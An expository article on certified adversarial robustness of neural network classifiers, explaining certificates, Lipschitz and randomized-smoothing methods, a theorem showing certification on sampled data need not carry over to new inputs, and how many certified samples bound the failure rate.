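# Whether certified robustness carries over to new data, and how much data certification would need

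## What does a robustness certificate prove?

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same output for every input within a stated distance of one given input. Researchers developed these proofs in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but that a trained neural network assigns to a different class. They usually compute certificates for the inputs in a finite dataset. The network then processes new inputs, and it is not obvious how much the existing certificates imply about those.

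### Classifiers and small changes to their inputs

A classifier takes an input of n numbers, where n is the input dimension, and returns one class from a fixed list. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has n = 784, with one brightness value per pixel, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. A neural network computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Engineers adjust the network's internal parameters on training data until its predictions match the known labels. They use separate validation data to choose between several trained networks or settings, and separate test data to measure how well the chosen network performs. Standard theory assumes that all this data, along with the inputs the network will receive in use, is drawn independently from one probability distribution, called the data distribution.

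Whether a change to an input counts as small depends on how one measures it. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, lists the three measures in common use. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all n numbers, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. With two-dimensional inputs, the points within a fixed distance of x form a diamond under ℓ1, a disc under ℓ2 and a square under ℓ∞. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), an ℓ2 change of length 1.0 can move one pixel through all 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by about 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. Much of the work on small photographs uses an ℓ2 distance of 36/255, about 0.141, which allows changing one value by 36 steps or a hundred values by 3.6 steps each.

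Ordinary networks can fail within distances of about this size. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) plot the scores of a standard network around one photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. The top score leads the next by 10.2 at the photograph, but this lead disappears after a move of about 0.07.

An attack algorithm can search for a small perturbation that changes a classifier's prediction, but failing to find one proves little, because a better algorithm may succeed. Cohen and colleagues recount that stronger attacks later broke many proposed defences. A certificate covers every perturbation up to the stated size, including those that no existing attack would find.

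### The certificate, its radius and certified accuracy

Write f(x) for the class that the network assigns to x. The classifier is robust at x, at radius r, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

A certifier is an algorithm that takes the network and the input x and either proves this condition or fails to. The distance for which the proof holds is the certified radius at x. A certifier is sound if it never certifies an input at which the condition is false. Soundness concerns the mathematics, and *Getting A-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) showed that rounding errors in software can make a computed radius slightly too large. A sound certifier is also complete if it fails only when a nearby input with a different class exists. Most certifiers that run on large networks are sound but incomplete. Their certified radius is therefore a lower limit on the distance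 to the nearest input of another class, and an input without a certificate may be fragile or may be robust in a way the certifier could not prove.

Certified accuracy is the share of a dataset's inputs that the network both classifies correctly and has a certificate for at a chosen radius. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the best recent figures. On CIFAR-10, at radius 36/255, one of its networks reaches a certified accuracy of 73.2%. The network classifies 85.0% of the unaltered photographs correctly, so it misclassifies 15.0% and classifies a further 11.8% correctly but without a certificate at that radius. A larger network, trained with added artificially generated images, reaches 81.7%. On ImageNet, a far harder collection with a thousand classes, the best figure is 41.2%.

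All these percentages are counts over particular images. For future inputs, the relevant quantity is the failure rate, which is the probability that an input drawn from the data distribution is not robust at the chosen radius. The failure rate depends on both the network and the distribution, and nobody can observe it directly. One minus the certified accuracy over the whole distribution would be an upper limit on the failure rate. It would usually be too high, because it also counts inputs that the network misclassifies consistently within the radius and robust inputs that the certifier could not certify.

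Estimating anything about the distribution requires fresh data, meaning samples that played no part in training or choosing the network. Training images are far from fresh, since some training methods aim for certificates on exactly those images. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives every wrong class a bonus during training, so the network does well only once the correct class leads by enough to earn a certificate. Validation images are a milder problem, but they aren't fresh either if they were used to choose the network. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) trains each type of network with several learning rates (the size of the training steps) and keeps the one with the highest certified accuracy on a validation set. This is sensible practice, but the set is no longer fresh for the chosen network, whose score on it is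 partly due to luck.

### Three ways to obtain a certificate

**Verification of the network.** Most networks of this kind use ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Once each unit is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a linear function that a solver can handle exactly. However, a network with k units can require 2^k linear sub-problems in the worst case, according to *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that postpones splitting into cases for as long as it can, and demonstrated it on networks for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU units. Exact verification is still NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Li and colleagues describe the verification task as finding the smallest lead of the correct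 class over each rival anywhere within the radius. Relaxed verification computes a number guaranteed to be no larger than this smallest lead, so if the number is positive, the certificate is valid. Current tools combine exact and relaxed verification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool computes upper and lower bounds layer by layer. It combines this with branch and bound, which splits a problem into smaller cases (a ReLU unit active or inactive, for example) and bounds each one again.

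**A Lipschitz bound.** A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance t never moves the output by more than L times t. For a network, the output is the list of class scores, treated as a point in space. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on the network's constant, so a network whose layers all have constant 1 has constant at most 1, and researchers call it 1-Lipschitz. For an ordinary network, this bound is usually far too high. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that it was about 40 times their estimate of the true constant in a network trained without controlling the layers' constants. This is why most work in this line constrains the layers during training.

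The certificate itself then takes one line of arithmetic. If the input moves by r, the point formed by the scores moves by at most L·r. The most damaging move of that length lowers the top score by L·r/√2 and raises the runner-up by the same amount, which closes the gap between them by √2·L·r. (*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reaches the same factor by another route: each score has constant at most L, so their difference has constant at most √(L² + L²) = √2·L.) Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore obtain

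certified radius = (top score − runner-up score) / (√2·L).

For a 1-Lipschitz network and a radius of 36/255, the top score must lead by more than √2 × 0.141, or about 0.20. Such a network might give a photograph 0.70 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat". The lead is 0.25, so the certified radius is 0.25/1.414 ≈ 0.177, and the photograph passes. A second photograph with scores of 0.60 and 0.45 has a lead of 0.15 and a certified radius of only 0.106. Its certificate doesn't reach 36/255, so it does not count towards certified accuracy at that radius. The lead has to be judged together with L, the network's Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues computed a certified radius of about 0.24 for a 1-Lipschitz network around the same photograph where the standard network's lead of 10.2 vanished within 0.07.

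**Randomized smoothing** replaces a classifier's single prediction with a vote. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy, and predicts the most frequent class. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of an input x receives the winning class. In the two-class case, Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote cannot change within a radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) around x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. They show that the worst original classifier compatible with p has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation, and that even with this classifier the winning class keeps more than half the vote up to that radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The proof assumes nothing about the inside of the original classifier, so the method works on very large networks.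 However, the certificate applies only to the vote, not to the original classifier. It also holds only with a chosen high probability, because p has to be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) gives a figure of around 2,000 copies per input.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of certified networks tend to slide between statements of very different strength:

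- This input is stable: the prediction at one given x does not change within radius r.
- Most future inputs will be stable: the failure rate is low.
- Every input is stable: the network has global robustness, that is, robustness at every point of a whole region and not only at sampled ones.
- The predictions are correct.

A certificate proves only that one particular input is stable. In the verification competition, for example, a problem might consist of one network, one image, one radius and a time limit, so a hundred images make a hundred separate problems.

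A certificate for x is a theorem about x and a fixed function f, so it remains true even if the network later fails on some other input or the data distribution shifts. Changing the network does end the certificate's usefulness, because retraining produces a different function that needs its own proof. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness varies greatly with the random seed used in training, even when the training procedure is otherwise the same.

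Proofs that individual inputs are stable do not establish how likely a future input is to be stable. Deriving a failure rate from certificates requires an assumption about where the certified inputs came from. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defines certified accuracy both as an average over a dataset and as an expectation over the distribution, and connects the two through standard statistical inequalities. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) takes the same step for random perturbations, and states the condition that the examples be independent draws from the distribution. Randomized smoothing also needs an assumption about the source of the inputs, even though its certificates are probabilistic, because their probability concerns the noise added to one input and not the choice of the input.

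The claim that every input is stable is stronger still. No classifier that uses two classes on a connected region can satisfy it, because the region must contain a boundary between them. This limit also applies to classifiers with a Lipschitz bound. The constant L holds across the whole input space, but the certified radius also depends on the top score's lead over the second, which varies between inputs. A new photograph whose two best scores are nearly equal gets a certified radius close to zero, even if L is small.

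A certificate does not show that a prediction is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a network that is confidently wrong at x can have a valid certificate there, which guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input. It has a certificate at every input, its failure rate is zero and it is globally robust, but on ten equally common classes it is right one time in ten. They add that if an attacker alters an input before it reaches the certifier, the altered version may receive a certificate for the wrong class.

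Certified accuracy partly fixes this by counting only inputs with the right prediction. This is possible because the dataset is labelled, but the prediction for a new, unlabelled input can't be checked this way. Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy over the distribution is a lower bound on accuracy against any attacker who stays within the radius. This holds if inputs with different true labels lie at least twice the radius apart and an input's true label does not change within the radius.

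A certificate carries over to inputs very close to its own. If x has certified radius r and x′ lies at a distance t smaller than r, then x′ receives the same class and is robust at radius r − t, because the ball of that radius around x′ lies inside the certified ball around x. This rarely helps with new data, which is usually too far away. For example, two grey images that differ by a tenth of the brightness range in 200 of their 784 pixels are 0.1 × √200 ≈ 1.41 apart, ten times the radius of 36/255. A certificate with that radius does not constrain f at that distance. Using a collection of certificates to draw conclusions about inputs further away requires an added premise, either about how the network behaves between the certified points or about how the points entered the sample.

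## Can a network be certified on all available data and still fail on the next input?

Yes. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) proves this by constructing a network and a family of data distributions for which every input in the training and validation sets can be robust, yet a future input has a positive probability of lying exactly on the network's decision boundary (the surface where its predicted class changes). At such an input, arbitrarily small perturbations change the prediction. This result is the last part of a longer theorem. It matters which part one cites, because other parts concern networks that are unstable on the data already available, which certification would expose.

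The theorem extends an earlier one by Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*. They fix a network architecture (the number of layers and of units in each layer) and construct classification problems that no network of this architecture can solve stably. Given enough samples, some network of this size labels all the training and validation data correctly. But every network of this size, however it is trained, gives wrong answers arbitrarily close to at least q of the data points, where q is chosen in advance. The required sample size grows with q and with the size of the network. A network of different dimensions can be both accurate and stable on the same data. The proof places inputs along a line so that the two classes alternate, and gives the inputs of one class a tiny offset in a second coordinate. A small network can separate the classes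 by this offset, but an attacker can erase it with an equally tiny change. Without the offset, the network would have to switch class from each data point to the next, and a ReLU network of fixed size can switch only a limited number of times along a line. In the 2023 theorem, the stable network has the same architecture as the unstable one, so a lack of units no longer explains the instability.

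### The assumptions and the three parts

The inputs lie in the cube [−1, 1]^n, with n at least 2, and each has label 0 or 1. The training and validation sets together contain M inputs, drawn independently from one distribution. Inputs with different labels are at least a fixed distance apart, which excludes the trivial case of two classes that touch.

The networks have at least two layers, with at least 2n units in the first. Their activation functions are constant below some threshold and strictly monotone above it, which includes ReLU but not the classical sigmoid. The last layer outputs 1 if its score is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The loss can be any function that compares the prediction with the label at each data point and is zero only when they agree. The theorem considers robustness at any ℓ2 radius r smaller than ε/(2√n), where ε is a number between 0 and √n − 1 that sets the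 scale of the construction.

Part (i) concerns a network that labels all training and validation data correctly but is unstable on almost half of them. For any q between 0 and 1/2, with probability at least 1 − exp(−2q²M), the sample contains at least (1/2 − q)M inputs, rounded down, at which arbitrarily small perturbations change the class. With M = 1,000 and q = 0.05, this means at least 450 unstable inputs with a probability above 99%. An attacker doesn't need to search for the perturbation, because a random one from the ball of radius r around the input changes the class with probability at least 1 − 1/2^n. A single random perturbation works on m unstable inputs at once with probability at least 1 − m/2^n, which is 99.9% for n = 20 and m = 1,000. A sound certifier would not certify any of these inputs, so running one would show that the network isn't robust.

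According to part (ii), a robust network with the same architecture also exists for the same distribution. It labels all the data correctly and is robust at radius r at every training and validation input, however many there are. The parameters of the robust and unstable networks can be arbitrarily close together or arbitrarily far apart.

Part (iii) keeps this robust network and changes the distribution. Under (a), Bastounis and colleagues find distributions on which the network still labels everything correctly but is unstable on nearly half the data. Certification would detect this too. Under (b), they find distributions on which the network can pass certification. If they alter the distribution in k places, all M inputs are robust with probability (1 − k/2^(n+1))^M, and each future input has probability k/2^(n+1) of being unstable to arbitrarily small perturbations.

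### A cube inside a sphere

The proof starts from a cube centred at the origin, with its faces at distance 1/√n. Each of its 2^n vertices has the form (±1/√n, …, ±1/√n). The squares of the n coordinates add up to 1, so the vertices all lie on the unit sphere. Class 1 consists of these vertices. Each has probability 1/2^(n+1), so together they account for half of the distribution.

Class 0 accounts for the other half and occupies the part of the unit sphere outside a larger cube, whose faces are at distance (1 + ε)/√n from the origin. Every class-0 input thus has at least one coordinate larger than (1 + ε)/√n in absolute value, and lies more than ε/√n away from every vertex of the smaller cube. The theorem does not specify how class 0 is spread over this region, so it covers uncountably many distributions.

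The "tight network" predicts class 1 exactly when every coordinate lies between −1/√n and 1/√n, so its decision boundary is the surface of the cube. It needs one hidden unit for each of the 2n faces. Each unit adds zero to the score when the input is on the inner side of its face and a negative amount when the input is beyond it, so the score reaches zero only inside the cube. The tight network labels every input correctly. But each class-1 input sits at a corner of the cube, so a small perturbation keeps it inside only if no coordinate moves outwards, which has probability 1/2^n for a random perturbation. This is the unstable network of part (i), and "nearly half the data" is the share of class 1 in the sample.

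A second network, the wide network, uses the same units with slightly different biases. Its faces lie at distance (1 + ε/2)/√n, halfway between the vertices and the class-0 region. Each vertex is ε/(2√n) inside the boundary, and each class-0 input is more than ε/(2√n) outside it. The wide network is therefore correct and robust at every input the distribution can produce, as part (ii) requires.

For part (iii)(b), we multiply the coordinates of k vertices by 1 + ε/2, which moves them outwards onto the corners of the wide network's cube. They keep their label and probability. The wide network's boundary belongs to class 1, so it still assigns them to class 1 and its accuracy remains 100%. But these k inputs now have the weakness that all the vertices had under the tight network. Moving all 2^n vertices this way gives part (iii)(a).

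In two dimensions the cubes are squares. With ε = 0.4, the tight network's square extends to ±1/√2 ≈ ±0.707 along each axis, and the wide network's square extends to ±1.2/√2 ≈ ±0.849. Each class 0 point must have a coordinate whose absolute value exceeds 1.4/√2 ≈ 0.990, so the four points (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) can serve as class 0.

| Input | Class | Probability | Distance to the tight network's boundary | Distance to the wide network's boundary |
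|---|---|---|---|---|
| (±0.707, ±0.707), four vertices | 1 | 1/8 each | 0 | 0.141 |
| (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) | 0 | 1/8 each | 0.293 | 0.151 |
| (0.849, 0.849), which replaces (0.707, 0.707) in the changed distribution | 1 | 1/8 | misclassified | 0 |

On the original distribution, every input is robust under the wide network at the usual radius of 36/255 ≈ 0.1412, since the smallest distance to the boundary is 0.1414. After the change, the input (0.849, 0.849) is not robust at any radius. Adding a millionth to its first coordinate moves it out of the square and into class 0.

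The changed data are no harder to classify robustly in principle. The moved vertex is now 0.862 from the nearest class-0 input, up from 0.765. A third network, with a square that reaches to 0.919, would label all eight inputs correctly and be robust at each of them up to a radius of 0.07. The wide network fails because its boundary runs through one of the data points.

### How often the sample hides the failure

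A draw from the changed distribution lands on any given moved vertex with probability 1/2^(n+1). The k moved vertices are distinct, so the probabilities add, and a future input is one of them with probability

failure rate = k/2^(n+1).

All other inputs are robust at radius r. One draw therefore avoids the moved vertices with probability 1 − k/2^(n+1), and because the draws are independent, all M of them do so with probability

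(1 − k/2^(n+1))^M.

(The statement of the theorem has (1 − 1/2^(n+1))^(Mk) in this place, while the proof arrives at the formula above. The two agree for k = 1. For larger k the version in the statement is slightly too high: with n = 2, k = 4 and one draw, it gives 59%, although the moved vertices make up exactly half of the distribution.)

In the two-dimensional example, k = 1 and the failure rate is 1/8, so ten samples all miss the moved vertex with probability (7/8)^10 ≈ 0.26. An engineer who draws ten inputs and checks each with a complete certifier will therefore find the wide network correct and robust on all of them about one time in four. The next input still has a 1/8 chance of being unstable. All ten certificates are correct, but none covers the top right corner, because the sample has no class-1 input there.

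In two dimensions, an engineer might notice the empty corner. In ten dimensions there are 1,024 vertices, and with k = 1 the failure rate is 1/2,048, or about 0.05%. A sample of 1,000 inputs contains no failures with probability (1 − 1/2,048)^1,000 ≈ 0.61. Such a sample has about 500 class-1 inputs, some of them repeated, and misses about 630 of the 1,024 vertices on average, so the absence of the one moved vertex does not stand out.

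Moving more vertices makes the failure more frequent but also easier to find. With k = 20 moved vertices in n = 10 dimensions, the failure rate rises to about 1%, and the probability that 1,000 samples are all clean falls to about 0.005%. Both results depend on n and k only through the failure rate, k/2^(n+1).

### Why ordinary training does not separate the two networks

On the original distribution, the wide network is robust and the tight network is not, but neither the training loss nor validation data can distinguish them. Both networks label every possible sample correctly, so any loss that the theorem allows is zero for both. They differ only in the shell between their cubes, where the original distribution never produces an input.

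Engineers often add a penalty that keeps the network's parameters small. The proof covers this case by multiplying both sides of the inequality for each face by a positive number κ, which changes neither the cubes nor the predictions. The two networks have identical weights, and their biases differ by κε/(2√n). In the two-dimensional example, this difference is 0.141 for κ = 1 and 0.00014 for κ = 0.001. The penalty thus brings the two networks' parameters closer together without making the unstable network more stable. With ReLU units and equal κ, the robust network has slightly larger biases, so the penalty would slightly favor the unstable one.

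Controlling the Lipschitz constant fails for a similar reason. The paper multiplies the input of each hidden unit's threshold comparison by a small factor β, which makes the Lipschitz constant of the score arbitrarily small but leaves the score's sign unchanged at every input. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) points out more generally that dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant L makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its decision boundary, accuracy or robustness. Suppose a network has constant 50 and a score of 5 at some two-class input. Rescaling gives constant 1 and a score of 0.1. The certified radius stays the same because it depends on the score divided by the constant, which is 0.1 in both cases. A small constant is therefore useful only if training also keeps the scores large at the data points.

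Bastounis and colleagues go further and write that small Lipschitz constants can make the problem worse. This is true only in the sense that both networks are harder to tell apart by their parameters when their weights are small, which doesn't change their robustness. Zhou and Tyukin, two of Bastounis's coauthors, returned to the subject in *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models*, which deals with random changes to prompts. That paper also argues that small constants are not sufficient, because random changes can shift the average output of a part of the model. The shift cannot exceed the Lipschitz constant times the average size of the change, so here too one has to compare it with the distance to the decision threshold.

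Requiring a gap between the classes does not help either, since the original distribution already has one and the tight network places its boundary at the edge of it. Requiring a minimum distance between the data points and the boundary would help. Adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed versions of each input, aims at this. The paper calls it a potential remedy but objects that one would have to check every point in the ball around each input, which can be overwhelming when n is large.

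This objection is weaker against training methods that aim for certificates, since a certifier bounds the scores over the whole ball without checking each point. Such a method would reject the tight network, which has a radius of zero at every class-1 input in the sample. But a clean sample from the changed distribution would give no grounds for rejecting the wide network, because that network has a sufficient radius at every input the method can examine.

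### What a certifier returns at a moved vertex

If the moved vertex arrives as a new input, no sound certifier can return a positive radius for it, because the wide network assigns arbitrarily close inputs to the other class. This is easiest to see for certificates based on a Lipschitz bound.

Suppose a network outputs a single score s(x) and predicts class 1 when s(x) ≥ 0 and class 0 otherwise. Béthune and colleagues state that if s is 1-Lipschitz, the prediction at x cannot change within a distance of |s(x)|. This distance is the certified radius, and it is zero at any point on the decision boundary, where s(x) = 0.

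A concrete score for the wide network is

s(x) = (1 + ε/2)/√n − max |x_i|,

where the maximum runs over the n coordinates. A move of length t changes no coordinate by more than t, so this score is 1-Lipschitz, and it is non-negative exactly inside the wide network's cube. In the two-dimensional example it equals 0.849 − 0.707 ≈ 0.141 at an unmoved vertex, which certifies a radius of 0.141. At (1, 0) it equals −0.151, which certifies class 0 within 0.151. At the moved vertex (0.849, 0.849) it is zero.

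Even the best possible score, the signed distance, gives a radius of zero on the boundary. The signed distance is the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) includes a short proof that this function is 1-Lipschitz for any two-class classifier on a bounded, path-connected region. Béthune and colleagues note that its certificates are exact, meaning each equals the distance to the nearest input of the other class.

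The choice of score does matter at the other inputs. In both the wide and the tight network from the proof, the score before the final threshold is zero throughout the cube. A margin-based certificate computed from that score would assign radius zero to every class-1 input, including those that are robust. The certificate would be sound but useless, and the wide network would fail certification on half of its data. It passes only with a complete verifier or a more informative score, such as the one above. Part (iii)(b) concerns robustness itself and does not establish that a given certifier can prove it.

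Bastounis and colleagues write that there is "no guarantee whatsoever that the certificate remains valid for future samples". Read literally, this is misleading, because the certificates for the sampled inputs do remain valid, but they give no guarantee for a different input. If the system computes a certificate for each new input and declines to answer when there is none, it will detect the moved vertex.

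### How closely real data resemble the construction

The theorem shows that such distributions exist, and one is enough to refute the claim that certifying a network on all available data guarantees that it will be robust on the next input. The theorem doesn't refute the weaker claim that a clean sample makes a high failure rate unlikely, which the calculation for k = 20 suggests is sound.

The order of the choices in part (iii) also limits its scope. The proof starts with the wide network and then moves probability onto its boundary. In practice, the data come first and the network depends on them. Training could in principle still produce the wide network, since it labels the changed data perfectly. But the theorem gives no probability that a real training method would produce it rather than one of the many other networks that fit the same data, some of which are robust at every input.

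At a fixed radius r, the example does not require the moved vertices to lie exactly on the boundary, an event that normally has probability zero under a smoothly spread distribution. One could instead spread the probability of each moved vertex over a tiny region just inside the corner. These inputs would no longer be unstable to arbitrarily small perturbations, but they would still lie within r of the boundary, so the failure rate at radius r would still be k/2^(n+1).

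Accurate and robust classifiers probably exist for real images, as they do for the cube, and the difficulty lies in obtaining one. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes lie in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the smallest ℓ∞ distance between a test image and a training image of another class is 0.220, about seven times the usual perturbation radius of 0.031. In all four datasets the separation was at least three times the usual radius, apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images. The paper also proves that if the classes of a distribution lie at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is accurate and robust at radius r everywhere on the data. Yang and colleagues add that their measurements concern samples, and that closer pairs may exist but be too rare to appear in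 a test set, just as a moved vertex goes unnoticed if it is not sampled.

Near their data, real networks seem to behave quite differently from the cube example, where almost every random perturbation at a corner changes the prediction, however small it is. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, which shares several authors with the theorem, trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In the median pair, an attack changed the prediction for 90% of the correctly classified test images. The researchers then applied 2,000 random perturbations to each vulnerable image. Perturbations up to twice as large as the smallest successful attack changed the prediction for only 0.17% of the images. The share rose to 2.6% at up to five times the size and 41% at up to ten times.

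Sutton and colleagues prove that if an input lies a short distance from a flat boundary, the share of random perturbations that cross it is exponentially small in the input dimension n, because a random direction in high dimensions is almost at right angles to the shortest way across. If the input lies on the boundary at a sharp corner, almost every direction leads out of its class. Their measurements suggest that vulnerable photographs are usually close to a fairly flat boundary, but cannot rule out rare inputs at a corner, since the test set might not contain any. The paper contrasts its aim of explaining instabilities typical of a broad class of problems with results that show only that some tasks exist on which accurate classifiers are unstable.

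Some results show which of the many perfect fits a training method selects. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, is biased towards non-robust two-layer ReLU networks even where robust ones exist. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) finds the same for clustered data, where the trained network classifies new inputs well but is not robust. Both go beyond part (i) of the theorem, which only establishes that an unstable perfect fit exists. In *Feature Averaging* (2024), by contrast, gradient descent with more detailed labels finds a robust network, although a non-robust network also has perfect accuracy on unaltered inputs. None of this makes the hidden failure of part (iii)(b) more likely. The 2022 result concerns instability at the training inputs, where a certifier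 would find it.

Bastounis and colleagues relate the missing vertices in part (iii)(b) to "dark data", data that exist but that nobody has access to, and argue that high-dimensional distributions could be a real source of such data. They write that minimising the risk requires certifying the network on datasets whose size is exponential in n. They consider this particularly relevant to safety-critical uses, where someone must calculate and bound the risk of failure in advance. The number of vertices does grow exponentially, and a sample must be of comparable size before it is likely to include a particular vertex. But the probability that a future input is that vertex shrinks at the same rate. For a grey image with n = 784 and a single moved vertex, it is about 5 × 10^−237. Whether certification needs exponentially many samples therefore depends on how small a failure rate one wants to rule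 out.

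## How many certified samples bound the failure rate on future inputs?

If 3,000 fresh samples all receive a certificate, the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, for any network and any input dimension. Finding one particular rare failure can still take a number of samples that grows exponentially with n.

### When every sample passes

Suppose an engineer fixes a network and a radius r, draws M fresh samples independently from the data distribution, and runs a sound certifier on each. If the failure rate is p or more, each sample receives a certificate with probability at most 1 − p, because the certifier is sound. All M samples therefore pass with probability at most

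(1 − p)^M ≤ e^(−pM).

This is no larger than a chosen error probability b once

M ≥ ln(1/b)/p.

For 95% confidence, b = 0.05 and ln(1/b) ≈ 3.0, so the engineer needs about 3/p samples. With p = 0.001, that is 2,996 samples for 95% confidence and about 4,600 for 99%.

The 95% confidence applies to the procedure, not to any individual network. An engineer who applies this test to many networks that each fail on at least 0.1% of inputs will wrongly accept at most one in twenty of them.

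The formula does not depend on n, on the number of parameters, or on the number of classes, because each check contributes only a yes or a no. A high input dimension can make certificates harder to compute and robust networks harder to train. Both effects change how many samples pass, but not how many the engineer needs. An incomplete certifier makes the bound more pessimistic but leaves it valid.

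Yes-or-no results alone can't give the same guarantee with many fewer samples. A network with a failure rate of exactly p has no failures among M samples with probability (1 − p)^M, so with fewer samples it would pass the test too often.

### When some samples fail

Most networks fail on some samples. For k failures among M samples, the exact bound on the failure rate is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability b. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests the reliability of control policies under noise, computes it as the 1 − b quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and M − k. The paper also distinguishes the confidence level, which concerns chance variation in the sample, from the largest failure rate one is willing to accept in use.

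With 3,000 samples and 95% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.10% for no failures, 0.16% for one and 0.35% for five. To keep the bound at 0.1%, the engineer needs about 4,740 samples if one fails and 10,500 if five fail. The sample size has to be fixed beforehand, because someone who keeps drawing samples until the result looks good enough will pass bad networks more often than b allows.

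Hoeffding's inequality is simpler but looser. With probability at least 1 − b,

failure rate ≤ observed share of failures + √(ln(1/b)/(2M)).

Hoeffding's inequality requires about 15,000 samples to show, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is at most 0.01 above the observed rate. If none of 3,000 samples fail, it gives a bound of 2.2%, which is 22 times the exact one, because it allows for as much random variation as a failure rate near one half would produce. The difference matters less when many samples fail. The CIFAR-10 network of Hu and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 73.2% on 10,000 test images. If those images were fresh, its certified accuracy on the whole distribution would be at least 72.0% with 95% confidence by Hoeffding's inequality, and at least about 72.5% by the exact method.

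Hoeffding's inequality also requires known limits on the quantity being averaged. For yes-or-no results these are 0 and 1. In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) instead average the probability that a random perturbation leaves the network's score for a class nearly unchanged. They use 100 images for each CIFAR-10 class and find averages between 99.52% and 99.91%. For every class, they report a probability below 0.16% that the average is off by more than five percentage points. With limits of 0 and 1, however, 100 images would only bound this probability at 61%. They get the smaller figure by setting the limits at five standard deviations of the measured values, which they justify with a test for a normal distribution. The images that matter here are rare ones with very low values, and such an image would break this assumption. The airplane result is also narrower, because the team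 concentrated on pictures of a single model, the Airbus A320-200.

The same sample-size limit applies when researchers test random changes to one input. *CC-Cert* (2021) points out that a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 10^−4 on the failure rate takes at least 10,000 transformed versions of that input, even if none of them fails, and about 30,000 at 95% confidence. Its own method reaches better bounds with fewer samples. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a language model produced no harmful output in the sample, the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval was zero, so the sample could not show that harmful outputs ever occur.

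### Where the exponential number comes from

In the cube construction, a single moved vertex gives the wide network a failure rate of 1/2^(n+1). Putting this rate into the zero-failure rule gives M ≈ 3 × 2^(n+1).

| Input dimension n | Failure rate with one moved vertex | Average number of inputs per failure | Samples needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 × 10^−4 | 2,048 | 6,100 |
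| 20 | 4.8 × 10^−7 | 2.1 million | 6.3 million |
| 30 | 4.7 × 10^−10 | 2.1 billion | 6.4 billion |
| 784 (grey image, 28 by 28) | 4.9 × 10^−237 | 2 × 10^236 | 6 × 10^236 |

The required sample size is exponential in n, as Bastounis and colleagues write, but it is always only about three times the average number of inputs between failures. At n = 784, an engineer who certifies a million fresh samples learns only that the failure rate is below 3 × 10^−6. The true rate is about 230 orders of magnitude lower, and no system will ever process enough inputs to reveal the difference.

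Now suppose that a fixed share of the vertices moves, say 2%. Class 1 has half the probability, so the failure rate is 1% in every dimension. About 300 samples are enough to detect it with 95% probability, whether n is 10 or 784, even though the number of bad vertices is astronomically large when n is 784. The exponential sample size is therefore due to the failure being exponentially rare, not to high dimension alone.

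### When rare failures matter

Even a failure rate of 0.1% allows a thousand failures a day if the network processes a million inputs daily. A failure rate of at most 0.01/N is enough to keep the probability of any failure in N uses below 1%. Establishing that rate takes about 300 × N samples, all of them certified, which is 300 million for a million uses. Testing in advance then takes far more computation than certifying each input when it arrives.

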